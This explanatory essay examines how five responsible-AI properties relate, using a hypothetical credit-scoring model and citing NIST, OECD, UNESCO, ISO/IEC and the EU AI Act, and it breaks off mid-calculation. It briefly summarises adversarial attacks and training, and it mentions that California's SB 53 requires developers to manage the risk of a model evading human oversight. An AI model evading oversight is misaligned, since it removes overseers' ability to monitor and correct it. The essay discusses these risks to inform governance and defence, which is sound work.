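# How fairness, transparency, explainability, robustness and controllability relate in AI principles

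## The five properties and the kinds of relation between them

Responsible AI is the practice of designing, building and using artificial intelligence to increase its benefits and reduce its risks. Governments, companies and standards bodies have published many lists of principles for it, and the lists overlap heavily. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) names seven themes that typically recur: privacy, accuracy, fairness, robustness, explainability, transparency and accountability. The lists differ more on where to place controllability, the ability of people to monitor, steer, correct or stop a system. The Australian government's principles, for instance, have no heading for controllability and put human oversight under accountability.

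Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, includes all five properties among the eight "dimensions" on its *Responsible AI* page, each with a one-line definition. Fairness is "considering impacts on different groups of stakeholders". Transparency means enabling people to make informed choices about their engagement with a system, and explainability means understanding and evaluating its outputs. AWS pairs robustness with veracity and asks for correct outputs "even with unexpected or adversarial inputs". Controllability is "having mechanisms to monitor and steer AI system behavior". The other three dimensions are privacy and security, safety, and governance.

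AWS groups the properties for practical reasons. Its public-sector blog warns that a lapse in any one area could dramatically affect an organization's ability to deliver on its mission. AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), a guide for teams that build AI products, uses the dimensions to help teams spot risks and organize their decisions. These are reasons to check all of the properties on the same system, but they don't establish whether the properties depend on one another. AWS also updates the list over time, and its publications differ. Another AWS page lists six dimensions and omits controllability, while the *Lens* lists ten because it separates privacy from security and veracity from robustness.

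One-line definitions are open to interpretation. A company can "consider" its impact on different groups without changing anything. Researchers need testable definitions to find out whether one property helps or harms another, and an example makes the definitions easier to compare.

For example, a lender might use a model that reads an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a score, the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The lender approves everyone who scores above a cut-off. The applicants fall into two groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment.

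### Fairness

Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups. The common measures of fairness disagree about which differences are unjustified. In a lending decision, let $A$ be the applicant's group (0 or 1) and $R$ the score, with $\hat{Y}=1$ if the loan is approved and $Y=1$ if the applicant repays it, or would repay it if approved.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

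$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1\}$$

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as an alternative, compares only people whose outcomes are the same:

$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y\}, \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Applicants who would repay must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and the same applies to applicants who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only for applicants who would repay.

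Calibration concerns the score, whatever the lender then does with it. A score of 0.8 should mean an 80% chance of repayment in either group:

$$\Pr\{Y=1 \mid R=r, A=0\} = \Pr\{Y=1 \mid R=r, A=1\} = r$$

*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) uses a slightly looser condition, sufficiency, under which the repayment rate at each score must be the same across groups but need not equal the score.

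In a simplified, hypothetical example, the model gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.3, and the lender approves applicants who score 0.9.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Score 0.9 (approved) | 700 | 400 |
| Score 0.3 (refused) | 300 | 600 |
| Repayment rate at score 0.9 | 90% | 90% |
| Repayment rate at score 0.3 | 30% | 30% |
| Approval rate, all applicants | 70% | 40% |
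| Approval rate, people who would repay | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| Approval rate, people who would default | 25% | 8.7% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, but it fails demographic parity by 30 percentage points. It also fails equalized odds, because the lender refuses a third of the good payers in group 1 and an eighth of those in group 0. A set of impossibility theorems addresses whether a lender could satisfy all the measures at once.

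Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity would let a lender pick qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, so long as the percentages match. It would also rule out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates, whereas equalized odds always permits one. Calibrated scores can still lead to approvals that are less reliable for one group than for another. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) applied the most accurate decision rule to aggregate statistics on FICO scores, which are used to predict creditworthiness in the United States. Of the people whom the rule classed as safe, 91% in the white group did not default, against 79% in the black group. The gap arose because a cut-off treats everyone above it alike, and the two groups' scores were distributed differently over that range. An algorithm that equalized these rates,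 along with the corresponding rates among the people classed as risky, lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8%.

Individual fairness compares people rather than groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) requires that similar people receive similar treatment. Two applicants' chances of approval may differ by no more than the distance between the applicants on an agreed scale of similarity. The hard part is choosing the scale, which means deciding, for example, how similar a nurse with a short credit history is to a plumber with a long one. Hardt and colleagues note that a suitable scale can be hard to find in practice.

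Deleting the race column from a lender's data does not ensure that its model is fair, because the model can often predict race from the other columns. Hardt and colleagues call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for that reason.

### Transparency and explainability

Transparency means that information is available about a system's data, design, purpose and test results, and about the fact that it is in use. Explainability means that someone can describe how or why the system produced a particular output. Sanderson and colleagues report that developers sometimes use one word for the other.

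The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes three terms by the question each can answer in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the result means to the user. At the lender, the "what" is that a model trained on ten years of past loans scored the application at 0.3, below the cut-off. The "how" is the calculation, in which two missed payments, say, lowered the score more than a steady income raised it. The "why", in the applicant's terms, is that people with recent missed payments have often defaulted, and that a year of payments on time would probably change the result. Many writers use "explainability" for both the "how" and the "why".

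*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) instead treats explainability and interpretability as components of transparency, which it defines as how accessible and understandable a system's workings are to people without technical training. A lender that published its entire source code would not be transparent under this definition, because those people could not understand the code. The choice of definition therefore settles, without any data, some arguments about how the properties relate.

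Explanations also vary in how closely they follow the model. Sanderson and colleagues write that, strictly, an explanation would be the mathematics that leads from input to output, but hardly anyone could understand it for a network with millions of parameters. Developers therefore often use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces afterwards, for instance by fitting a simpler model that imitates the original. Such an explanation may not match what the model did, so the lender's letter could list missed payments as the reason when the score depended on a postcode.

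NIST's wording may change. NIST began revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) after the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion". On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, *SI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, for public comment. SI stands for super intelligence.

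### Robustness

Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when conditions change or someone tries to make it fail. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue in *Beyond generalization* that the word means little unless the speaker specifies four things: what stays stable, what changes, how much it can change, and how much deviation in performance is acceptable. For example, "Our model is robust" might become "accuracy stays within two points of its present level while unemployment stays below 10%".

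The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) divides the research into two main branches. One deals with natural changes, which happen without anyone intending harm. These include distribution shift, where the data a system is used on differs from the data it was trained on. For example, a lender's model trained on data from boom years may be used to score applicants in a recession. Freiesleben and Grote cite a real case from Thailand, where a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease had matched certified specialists during development but could not grade many of the images taken in clinics with poor lighting.

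The other branch deals with deliberate attack, as when a loan broker learns which small changes to a form push a score over the cut-off. Ordinary training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss $L$, a measure of error, over examples $x$ with correct labels $y$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right]$$

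Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this with a worst-case version:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L^{*}(\theta,x,y)\right], \quad \text{where} \quad L^{*}(\theta,x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

An adversary adds to each input the most damaging alteration $\delta$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$, and the model's error is then measured on the altered input. In adversarial training, the developer searches for the worst alteration of each training example, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered examples, and repeats. With this method, the team's best network for recognizing handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, while their network for small color photographs had 46% accuracy.

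A low worst-case loss is a guarantee only against the alterations in $\mathcal{S}$. For images, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel change by a small amount. For the lender, the set might contain every change that an applicant can make on paper without becoming more likely to repay. A model that resists all of these changes may still fail in a recession. Official lists differ over whether attacks belong under robustness. NIST and the AWS *Lens* discuss adversarial examples under security, but AWS's eight-item list puts them under robustness. A finding that "robustness" harms fairness may hold for one kind of robustness and not for the other.

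Robustness is most closely related to generalization, which means performing well on new cases drawn from the same conditions as the training data. Freiesleben and Grote hold that robustness presupposes generalization and also requires reliable performance in actual use. One of their examples is a loan model whose fairness is not stable. It starts out fair across groups, but after some months it charges marginalized groups higher interest because more privileged applicants have learned to game it.

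### Controllability

The fullest technical account of controllability is *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It defines controllability as the property of a system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. To be controllable, a system must represent its state to the controller, through internal parameters or observable characteristics, well enough for the controller to act. It must also accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

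The lender meets both if staff can watch scores and approval rates on a screen and suspend the model by pressing a button. If the button stops working, the system enters what ISO/IEC call an out-of-control state, in which it cannot listen for or carry out feasible instructions.

ISO/IEC allow a controller to be a person or "another external agent", which could be a second piece of software. This is one reason to keep controllability apart from human oversight. They call controllability a technical prerequisite of oversight, which also depends on people. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) counts someone as an overseer only if that person is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor consciously and to step in so as to reduce the risks substantially. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that oversight does not arise by accident and that a safe handover of control takes enough awareness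 of the situation. A loan officer who signs 300 refusals a day without reading them is not overseeing those decisions, despite being part of each one. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires more than this kind of involvement, because people must "effectively" oversee high-risk systems.

### One property without the others

With these definitions, the lender's model can have any one of the five properties and lack the rest, with one small exception.

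A lending model can be fair without being transparent, explainable, robust or controllable. Hardt and colleagues showed how to adjust the cut-offs of an existing score to satisfy equalized odds, using only the scores, group membership and repayment records. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, so the model can stay secret and unexplained. It can also lack robustness, with the groups' error rates diverging in the next downturn, and it can send its decisions straight to the payment system with no way for anyone to stop it.

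A lender that is transparent but has none of the other four properties publishes its model's training data, purpose and test results, including the unequal approval rates in the table above. The model is a large network, so the lender cannot explain any individual refusal. Publishing this information does not make the model fairer or more robust, and no one has built a way to override it.

A system can be explainable without having the other four properties. For example, a lender might automatically and secretly score applicants using a points table with six rules. An engineer with access could trace any refusal to its cause in a minute. But one rule deducts points for postcodes where mostly members of group 1 live, and an applicant can avoid the deduction by giving a cousin's address.

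Perhaps the least comfortable case is a model that is robust but has none of the other four properties. The model is undisclosed, its decisions cannot be explained, and no employee can halt it. It discriminates consistently, turning away good payers from group 1 at the same excessive rate in booms and recessions, whatever brokers try.

Controllability is the exception. Staff can suspend an unfair, brittle model without knowing how it works, and ISO/IEC remark that controllability can be important for systems whose techniques do not allow full explainability. But the first ISO/IEC condition requires some information to reach the controller, even if applicants and regulators never see it, so a controllable system is always transparent to somebody in a minimal sense.

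### Four kinds of relation

That exception is a connection between two definitions, and much of the debate confuses such connections with others that need different evidence. "Explainability supports fairness" could mean that a decision without reasons is unfair by definition, that explanations help an auditor detect discrimination, or that the methods which make a model explainable also change whom it approves. Each of these claims could be true while the others are false.

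**One property can presuppose another by definition.** Controllability presupposes an observable state, and human oversight presupposes controllability. NIST similarly writes that accountability, which is not one of the five properties, presupposes transparency. Experiments cannot overturn such a relation, but redefining the terms can create or remove it. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* treats explainability as a component of transparency, so by its definition a system without explanations cannot be fully transparent. NIST treats transparency and explainability as answering separate questions, so by its definitions such a system can be fully transparent.

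**One property provides evidence about another.** NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily fair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is. Publishing the lender's approval rates lets other people see the gap but does not change any decisions, so any improvement depends on what those people do about it.

Whether transparency helps an auditor check fairness depends on which information is disclosed. To test equalized odds, an auditor needs data on decisions, groups and outcomes, and the source code would not help. The outcome data are incomplete in lending, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues also proved that situations with different underlying causes, which people might judge quite differently, can produce identical data on all three. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to look at the features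 or at the workings of the model. Disclosure rules do not always require the relevant information, either. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* points out that the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret and use their output, but does not explicitly require transparency about fairness. A lender could therefore comply without disclosing the data an auditor needs.

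**A technique for one property changes another.** Experiments can test this causal claim and settle it, at least for the technique, data and measure they use. Sanderson and colleagues collected cases that point in opposite directions. Adversarial training can widen gaps in accuracy between groups even when the training data is balanced, whereas making a text classifier robust to swapped words, such as a change of gender, can make it fairer. Robustness therefore has no single effect on fairness. When a technique does cause harm, the next question is whether a better technique would avoid it. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that some trade-offs, where getting more of one property requires accepting less of another, are structurally unavoidable, and that careful design can soften the rest.

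**Two properties compete for the same money and time.** ISO/IEC define a "cost of control" that includes time, energy and materials, and NIST advises organizations to consider the resources that transparency measures consume. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary examples correctly, and extra capacity requires more computing power. Suppose the lender has one team and six months. It can audit approvals by group, test the model on data from past recessions, or build a stop button and train people to use it. If it chooses the recession tests, it cannot do the audit, and a manager may report that the lender traded fairness for robustness. A second team would have removed that conflict, but it would not close a gap between groups caused by the training method itself.

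## The view that the properties form one whole

Several of the best-known frameworks advise against working through the properties one at a time, as a lender does when it audits fairness this year and leaves robustness for next year.

In 2019 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. It states that its five principles "are complementary and should be considered as a whole". The OECD gives no reasons there, but the principles themselves contain some of the connections. They list human oversight among the safeguards for rights and fairness, and they ask for enough information that people harmed by an output can challenge it. In 2024 the OECD added to the principle on robustness, security and safety that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a misbehaving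 system.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, set out seven requirements that a system should meet to count as trustworthy. The group says that the seven are equally important and support each other.

The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, describes a framework of "interdependent values, principles and actions". The Recommendation, which member states apply voluntarily, describes human rights in similar terms, as interdependent and indivisible.

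NIST makes the strongest claim, in version 1.0 of its framework (a draft successor now exists). It writes that addressing the characteristics of trustworthy AI individually "will not ensure AI system trustworthiness", and that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

The four bodies agree that the properties belong together, but they divide them up differently:

| | OECD | European Commission | UNESCO | NIST |
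|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Under human rights and democratic values | Own heading, with diversity | Own heading | Own heading |
| Transparency | Shares a heading with explainability | Own heading | Shares a heading with explainability | Shares a heading with accountability |
| Explainability | Shares a heading with transparency | Under transparency | Shares a heading with transparency | Shares a heading with interpretability |
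| Robustness | Shares a heading with security and safety | Shares a heading with safety | No heading; closest is safety and security | Under validity and reliability |
| Controllability | No heading; split between rights and safety | Closest is human agency and oversight | Closest is human oversight and determination | No heading; human intervention appears under safety |

### The argument in four premises

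Taken together, these texts suggest an argument for treating the properties as one set:

1. A failure in one property can cancel the worth of the others.
2. Fairness and robustness are hard to verify in an opaque system.
3. Improving one property alone can move harm to another.
4. All of the properties serve the same people and the same rights.

If the premises are true, the lender should set requirements for all five properties at the start, test them on the same version of its model, and not launch the model if it fails badly on any of them.

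### Whether one failure spoils the rest

NIST gives examples of systems it considers undesirable because they have some good properties but lack others. These include systems that are highly secure but unfair, accurate but impossible to interpret, or secure, transparent and protective of privacy but inaccurate.

Of every 1,000 group 1 applicants to the hypothetical lender, 540 would repay, but the model refuses 180 of those 540. At group 0's refusal rate, it would refuse about 68, or roughly 112 fewer creditworthy people. If the model is also robust, this harm lasts longer, so unfairness turns robustness from a benefit into a drawback.

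Other failures do less damage. If a fair and accurate model comes with vague refusal letters, most applicants still get the right decision. The vague letters mainly hurt applicants whose files contain an error that a better letter would have helped them spot. A broken stop button does no harm until staff need it. NIST also notes that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting. For example, equal approval rates would have no meaning for a model that the same bank might use to forecast how much cash each branch needs.

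The premise works best for appeals. UNESCO wants people to know when an algorithm has informed a decision and to be able to get the reasons for a decision that affects their rights. It also wants them to be able to put their case to a designated employee who can review and correct the decision. Suppose the lender refuses someone because its records wrongly show a missed payment. To put this right, the applicant must find out that a model scored the application, learn that the missed payment counted, and reach an employee who can change the result. A reason is of little use if nobody can act on it, and a reviewer who cannot find out what drove the score may simply confirm it. An appeal therefore depends on transparency, explainability and controllability together, so the remark about the weakest characteristic is close to literally true here.

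Even a perfect appeals process would not solve the larger problem, which is that the model refuses creditworthy people in group 1 more often. Each of the 180 good payers would see only their own letter, and none of the letters would show this pattern, so someone has to measure fairness across the whole group.

### Checking an opaque model

NIST warns that opacity makes it hard to check a system's fairness, its security and how it changes over time. UNESCO expects public scrutiny to reduce discrimination. It says transparency can include showing whether fairness measures are in place, and that developers may have to share code or datasets when there are serious threats to human rights.

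An auditor checking a lender's model for fairness or robustness needs the lender's records more than its source code. To test robustness, the auditor can run applications from the last recession through the model and compare the scores with whether those borrowers repaid. Hiding the source code mainly makes it harder to find the cause of a bad result.

Some information is useful because it tells the auditor what to test. An auditor who doesn't know that the training data came from boom years may never think of the recession test. If the lender retrains the model every three months, an audit of the spring version may no longer be valid by autumn. The premise therefore supports ongoing access to data, test results and version histories more than it supports a demand that every model be explainable.

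The support between these properties also runs mostly in one direction. Transparency helps an auditor check fairness, but making a model fair does not make it more transparent. NIST's diagram similarly connects its characteristics but gives them different roles. It shows validity and reliability as the base for the others, and puts accountability and transparency in a vertical box beside them because they relate to all the rest.

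### Harm that moves

NIST describes how improving one property can damage others. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which then affects decisions about fairness. If the lender has few past borrowers from group 1, blurring the details in their records might prevent the model from distinguishing good payers in that group from bad ones.

Something similar could happen with robustness. Suppose brokers have been forging rent receipts, and the lender responds by removing rent history from the model. This makes the model harder to game, but applicants who have never had a credit card or a loan relied on rent history to show that they pay on time. If more of these applicants are in group 1, the model will now refuse more of that group's good payers. The fraud team will still report a success, because it measures only forged applications.

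The best practical reason for testing the properties together is that a change meant to improve one can damage another, and only someone who compared both measures before and after the change would see the damage. These cases show only that such damage can happen. NIST states that the characteristics influence each other, but it doesn't measure how often or how strongly, which takes experiments.

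The premise is also hard to reconcile with the European expert group's statement that the requirements support each other. If removing rent history makes the model more robust and less fair, the two properties are connected, but in this case they do not support each other. "One whole" can mean that the properties help each other, or only that a change in one affects another. Either meaning justifies testing them together, but only the first would give the lender a reason to expect that work on one property will improve the rest.

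### The same people and the same rights

UNESCO bases human rights on the dignity of every person, and it asks everyone involved with AI to respect those rights throughout a system's life. On this view, the five properties are different protections for the same person. A loan applicant, for example, has an interest in being treated equally, knowing that a model is in use, getting a reason for the decision, having a score that stays reliable in a recession, and having someone at the bank who can step in.

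That is a good reason not to let a lender choose one property and neglect the rest. It is a weaker reason to combine the requirements or the tests. Engineers can test brakes and seat belts separately, even though both protect the same passengers.

The people affected do not all want the same thing, either. Detailed reasons help a refused applicant, but brokers can use them to game the score. The lender then bears more defaults and may pass the cost on to honest borrowers through higher interest rates. Calling human rights indivisible does not remove this conflict. Indivisibility concerns the standing of the rights, meaning that a government may not honor some and disregard others. It does not settle the factual question of whether an engineering change that serves one right also serves another.

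### When the properties conflict

The main objection to the integrated view is that it offers no procedure for cases like this. Suppose the lender has two candidate models. Among people who would repay, Model A's approval rates differ by 5 percentage points between the groups, and its accuracy falls by 6 points on data from a recession. Model B's approval rates differ by 12 points, but its accuracy falls by only 1 point. Under the OECD's instruction to consider the principles as a whole, the lender must look at both sets of figures, but the instruction does not help it choose between the models.

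The OECD does leave room for judgment within individual principles. For example, it asks for plain information about the factors behind a decision "where feasible and useful". UNESCO deals with conflict between principles more directly, accepting that its principles may be in tension in any practical context. It calls for assessing the particular situation, guided by proportionality, and consulting a broad range of those affected. It also requires any limit on a human right to have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

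UNESCO also says that transparency and explainability may need balancing against privacy, safety and security. Under this guidance, the lender could keep its model's exact weights secret if publishing them would help brokers cheat. It would still have to give refused applicants reasons, because UNESCO says individuals should have access to the reasons for decisions affecting their rights. The lender would have to look for reasons that are specific enough to contest but hard to exploit. The guidance is less helpful for choosing between models A and B, since neither obviously breaches a right and each leaves some people worse off.

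The European expert group says in section 2.3 of its guidelines that tensions have no fixed solution. It asks for accountable deliberation and for reasoning based on evidence instead of intuition. It also says that some rights, such as human dignity, are not open to balancing, and that developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

According to NIST, measurements can reveal a trade-off and its size, but they "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". The answer depends on the values at stake, and organizations should reach it in a transparent and justifiable way. NIST also leaves open whether to use AI at all, so the lender could reject both models.

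The objection is partly right. The frameworks do provide a procedure, since they specify who should take part, what the decision-makers should consider and which outcomes are out of bounds. But they don't specify how much robustness a given gain in fairness is worth, so two lenders could both follow the guidance carefully and one could choose model A while the other chose model B. A defender of the frameworks could reply that this is appropriate, because a lender facing an imminent recession has different reasons from one whose customers have suffered years of discrimination. That seems reasonable, but it limits outside assessment. An assessor can check whether the lender deliberated and recorded its reasons, but will often have no basis in the framework for saying that it chose wrongly.

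### Equal importance, the weakest characteristic and balancing

The frameworks' general statements may also seem to rule out the balancing that they recommend. Whether they do depends on how literally one reads them. Suppose the lender could score each property from 0 to 1, with $q_i$ as the score for property $i$. On a literal reading of "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", overall trustworthiness $T$ would be the lowest score:

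$$T_{\text{weakest}} = \min_i q_i$$

Ordinary weighing would instead add up the scores, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$ for its importance, with weights that sum to 1:

$$T_{\text{weighted}} = \sum_i w_i q_i$$

The two rules can rank the same models differently. For example, one model might score 0.5 for fairness and 0.8 for each of the other four properties, while another scores 0.7 for all five. The first model ranks higher on an equally weighted average (0.74 to 0.70) but lower under the weakest-characteristic rule (0.5 to 0.7).

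The weakest-characteristic rule permits some trade-offs. The lender could give up a little robustness to improve fairness, as long as fairness was the lowest score and robustness did not fall below the new minimum. It could never make up for poor fairness with excellent robustness. NIST cannot mean the rule quite literally, because it also says that some characteristics matter more than others in a given situation, and a plain minimum treats them all alike.

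A more workable reading uses minimum standards. The lender sets one for each relevant property, rejects any model that fails one, and weighs the properties against each other only when choosing among the remaining models. This fits NIST's examples of undesirable systems and its advice that people should use judgment in choosing metrics and "precise threshold values". The difficult decision is then where to set the standards. A limit of 10 points on the gap between groups rules out model B, and a limit of 5 points on accuracy lost in a recession rules out model A, so a lender that insists on both limits has no model to launch.

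"Equal importance" is harder to defend as an arithmetical rule, because the result of equal weighting depends on how the framework's writers arranged their headings. For the same lender and applicants, transparency and explainability together would have two fifths of the total weight on a list of five properties, but one seventh under the European guidelines, which place explanations under transparency.

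The phrase makes more sense if it means that no requirement is optional in advance, and that a developer who gives one of them less weight in a particular case must justify doing so. Equal importance in this sense allows the requirements to be balanced against each other. It leaves open how much each should count in a given decision, so it is a more modest claim than it first appears.

Both the floors and the weakest-characteristic rule require the lender to measure each property separately, since a combined score could hide the one that is failing. The European Commission's expert group took this approach when it turned its guidelines into a practical tool. Its original assessment list was meant to help verify each of the seven key requirements. After a pilot of that list from June to December 2019, the group published a self-assessment checklist in July 2020 to help developers and deployers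 put the requirements into practice.

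## The view that each property is a separate requirement

Lawmakers and standards engineers often go further than measuring each property separately and make each one its own duty, which a particular party must meet and prove. AWS tells readers to treat the practices in its *Lens* as considerations, so a team that skips one breaks no rule. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act outlines ethical principles and turns some of them into binding requirements for high-risk AI systems, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains.

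Some systems are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products, and others because their use is listed in Annex III. Annex III includes scoring people's creditworthiness, so the lender's model is high-risk. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer is the organization that uses it. A lender that builds its own model is both. If it buys a model from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the lender is the deployer.

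### What each article requires

Article 10, in the European Commission's text of the Act as amended in 2026, requires a provider's training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The provider must examine the data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take measures against any it finds. It must also consider what the data are supposed to measure. The lender would have to ask whether its ten years of loan records come mostly from group 0, and whether "repaid on time" means the same for a teacher as for a seasonal worker.

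Article 10 does not name a measure of fairness. A provider could examine its data thoroughly and then aim for equal approval rates, equalized odds or neither.

Providers often need to know which group people belong to in order to look for bias, but EU privacy law gives special protection to data on matters such as ethnicity and health. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They may not pass the data on, and they must delete them once they have corrected the bias, if not sooner. The Omnibus also extends this permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, but it does not require anyone to look for bias in these cases.

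Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it requires the provider to supply instructions. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the circumstances that could change those levels. "When appropriate", they must also give its performance for specific groups, which is the closest the article comes to requiring transparency about fairness. The bank receives this information, but the article does not entitle a refused applicant to see it.

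Explainability has no article of its own among these requirements. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe any features that help to explain the system's output, but only "where applicable". A separate provision, Article 86, gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them.

Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can effectively oversee. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent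 people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Its robustness provisions cover errors and faults in the system or its environment, and its cybersecurity provisions cover deliberate attacks. For the lender, recessions therefore fall under robustness and brokers' tricks under cybersecurity.

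Under Article 16, the provider must ensure that the system meets every requirement, put it through a conformity assessment before release, and demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. For credit scoring, the Act lets the provider carry out the assessment itself, so the lender's own employees may be the first to decide whether its model passes.

### The timetable and the missing standards

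None of these duties binds the lender yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said the delay was mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

The late documents are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline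 of August 2025.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have since completed one standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first to support the EU AI Act, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its legal effect to October 14, 2026. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organizes its work, so for now no provider can use a harmonised standard to show that its system is fair, transparent, robust or controllable.

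The drafts show what the standards bodies intend. An earlier list on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, has a single draft for logging, transparency and human oversight. A later list there has a separate draft for each, as well as drafts on cybersecurity and risk management. Another planned document will describe how the standards relate to each other. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, it will contain no requirements, and following it will not create a presumption of compliance.

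According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the drafting of these standards more transparent. Separate requirements depend heavily on the standards, because a tester cannot measure a system against a word such as "appropriate" in Article 15.

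### A catalogue of qualities

Engineers separated the qualities of software long before the AI Act. ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 standard, extends an existing international model of software quality to AI. The model divides broad characteristics, such as reliability and usability, into narrower ones that an evaluator can assess individually. The standard places robustness under reliability and transparency under usability.

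It divides controllability in two. "User controllability", under usability, is the degree to which a user can step in appropriately and in time. "Intervenability", under security, is the degree to which an operator can step in to prevent harm. The lender could easily have one without the other. For example, a loan officer might be able to reverse a single refusal, which is user controllability, while no engineer is able to shut the model down overnight, which would be intervenability.

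The standard has no separate category for fairness or explainability. It includes fairness as one concern within a broader characteristic, the mitigation of societal and ethical risk. The standard therefore supports treating properties as separate requirements in general, but its categories do not match the five properties.

### Laws that regulate one property

Two American states have passed laws mostly about transparency. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of AI models trained with the most computing power. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish safety frameworks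 and to report such incidents within 72 hours.

Neither law limits the gap in error rates between groups, sets a minimum accuracy for changed conditions or entitles anyone to an explanation of a decision. Disclosure requirements do cover other properties. A framework under SB 53 must address, among other things, how the developer protects its models from theft and manages the risk that a model will evade human oversight. A developer with weak controls could comply by describing them honestly and following that description.

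This narrowness is practical because an official can check whether a framework is online and whether a report arrived on time without first deciding what fairness means. The laws show that a legislature can regulate one property almost alone, but not that doing so protects people from failures in the other properties.

### Why separate requirements are easier to enforce

The lender can test whether approval rates for people who would repay differ by less than 5 percentage points between the groups, but it cannot test a requirement that "the model must be trustworthy". Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, requires providers to test systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set beforehand. Otherwise, a lender could wait for the results and then choose whichever measure its model passed.

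The thresholds are probabilistic because a test covers only a sample of people. Suppose the lender tests its model on $n_0 = 720$ good payers from group 0 and $n_1 = 540$ from group 1, and the model approves shares $p_0 = 0.85$ and $p_1 = 0.82$ of them. The gap is 3 points, with a 95% margin of error of

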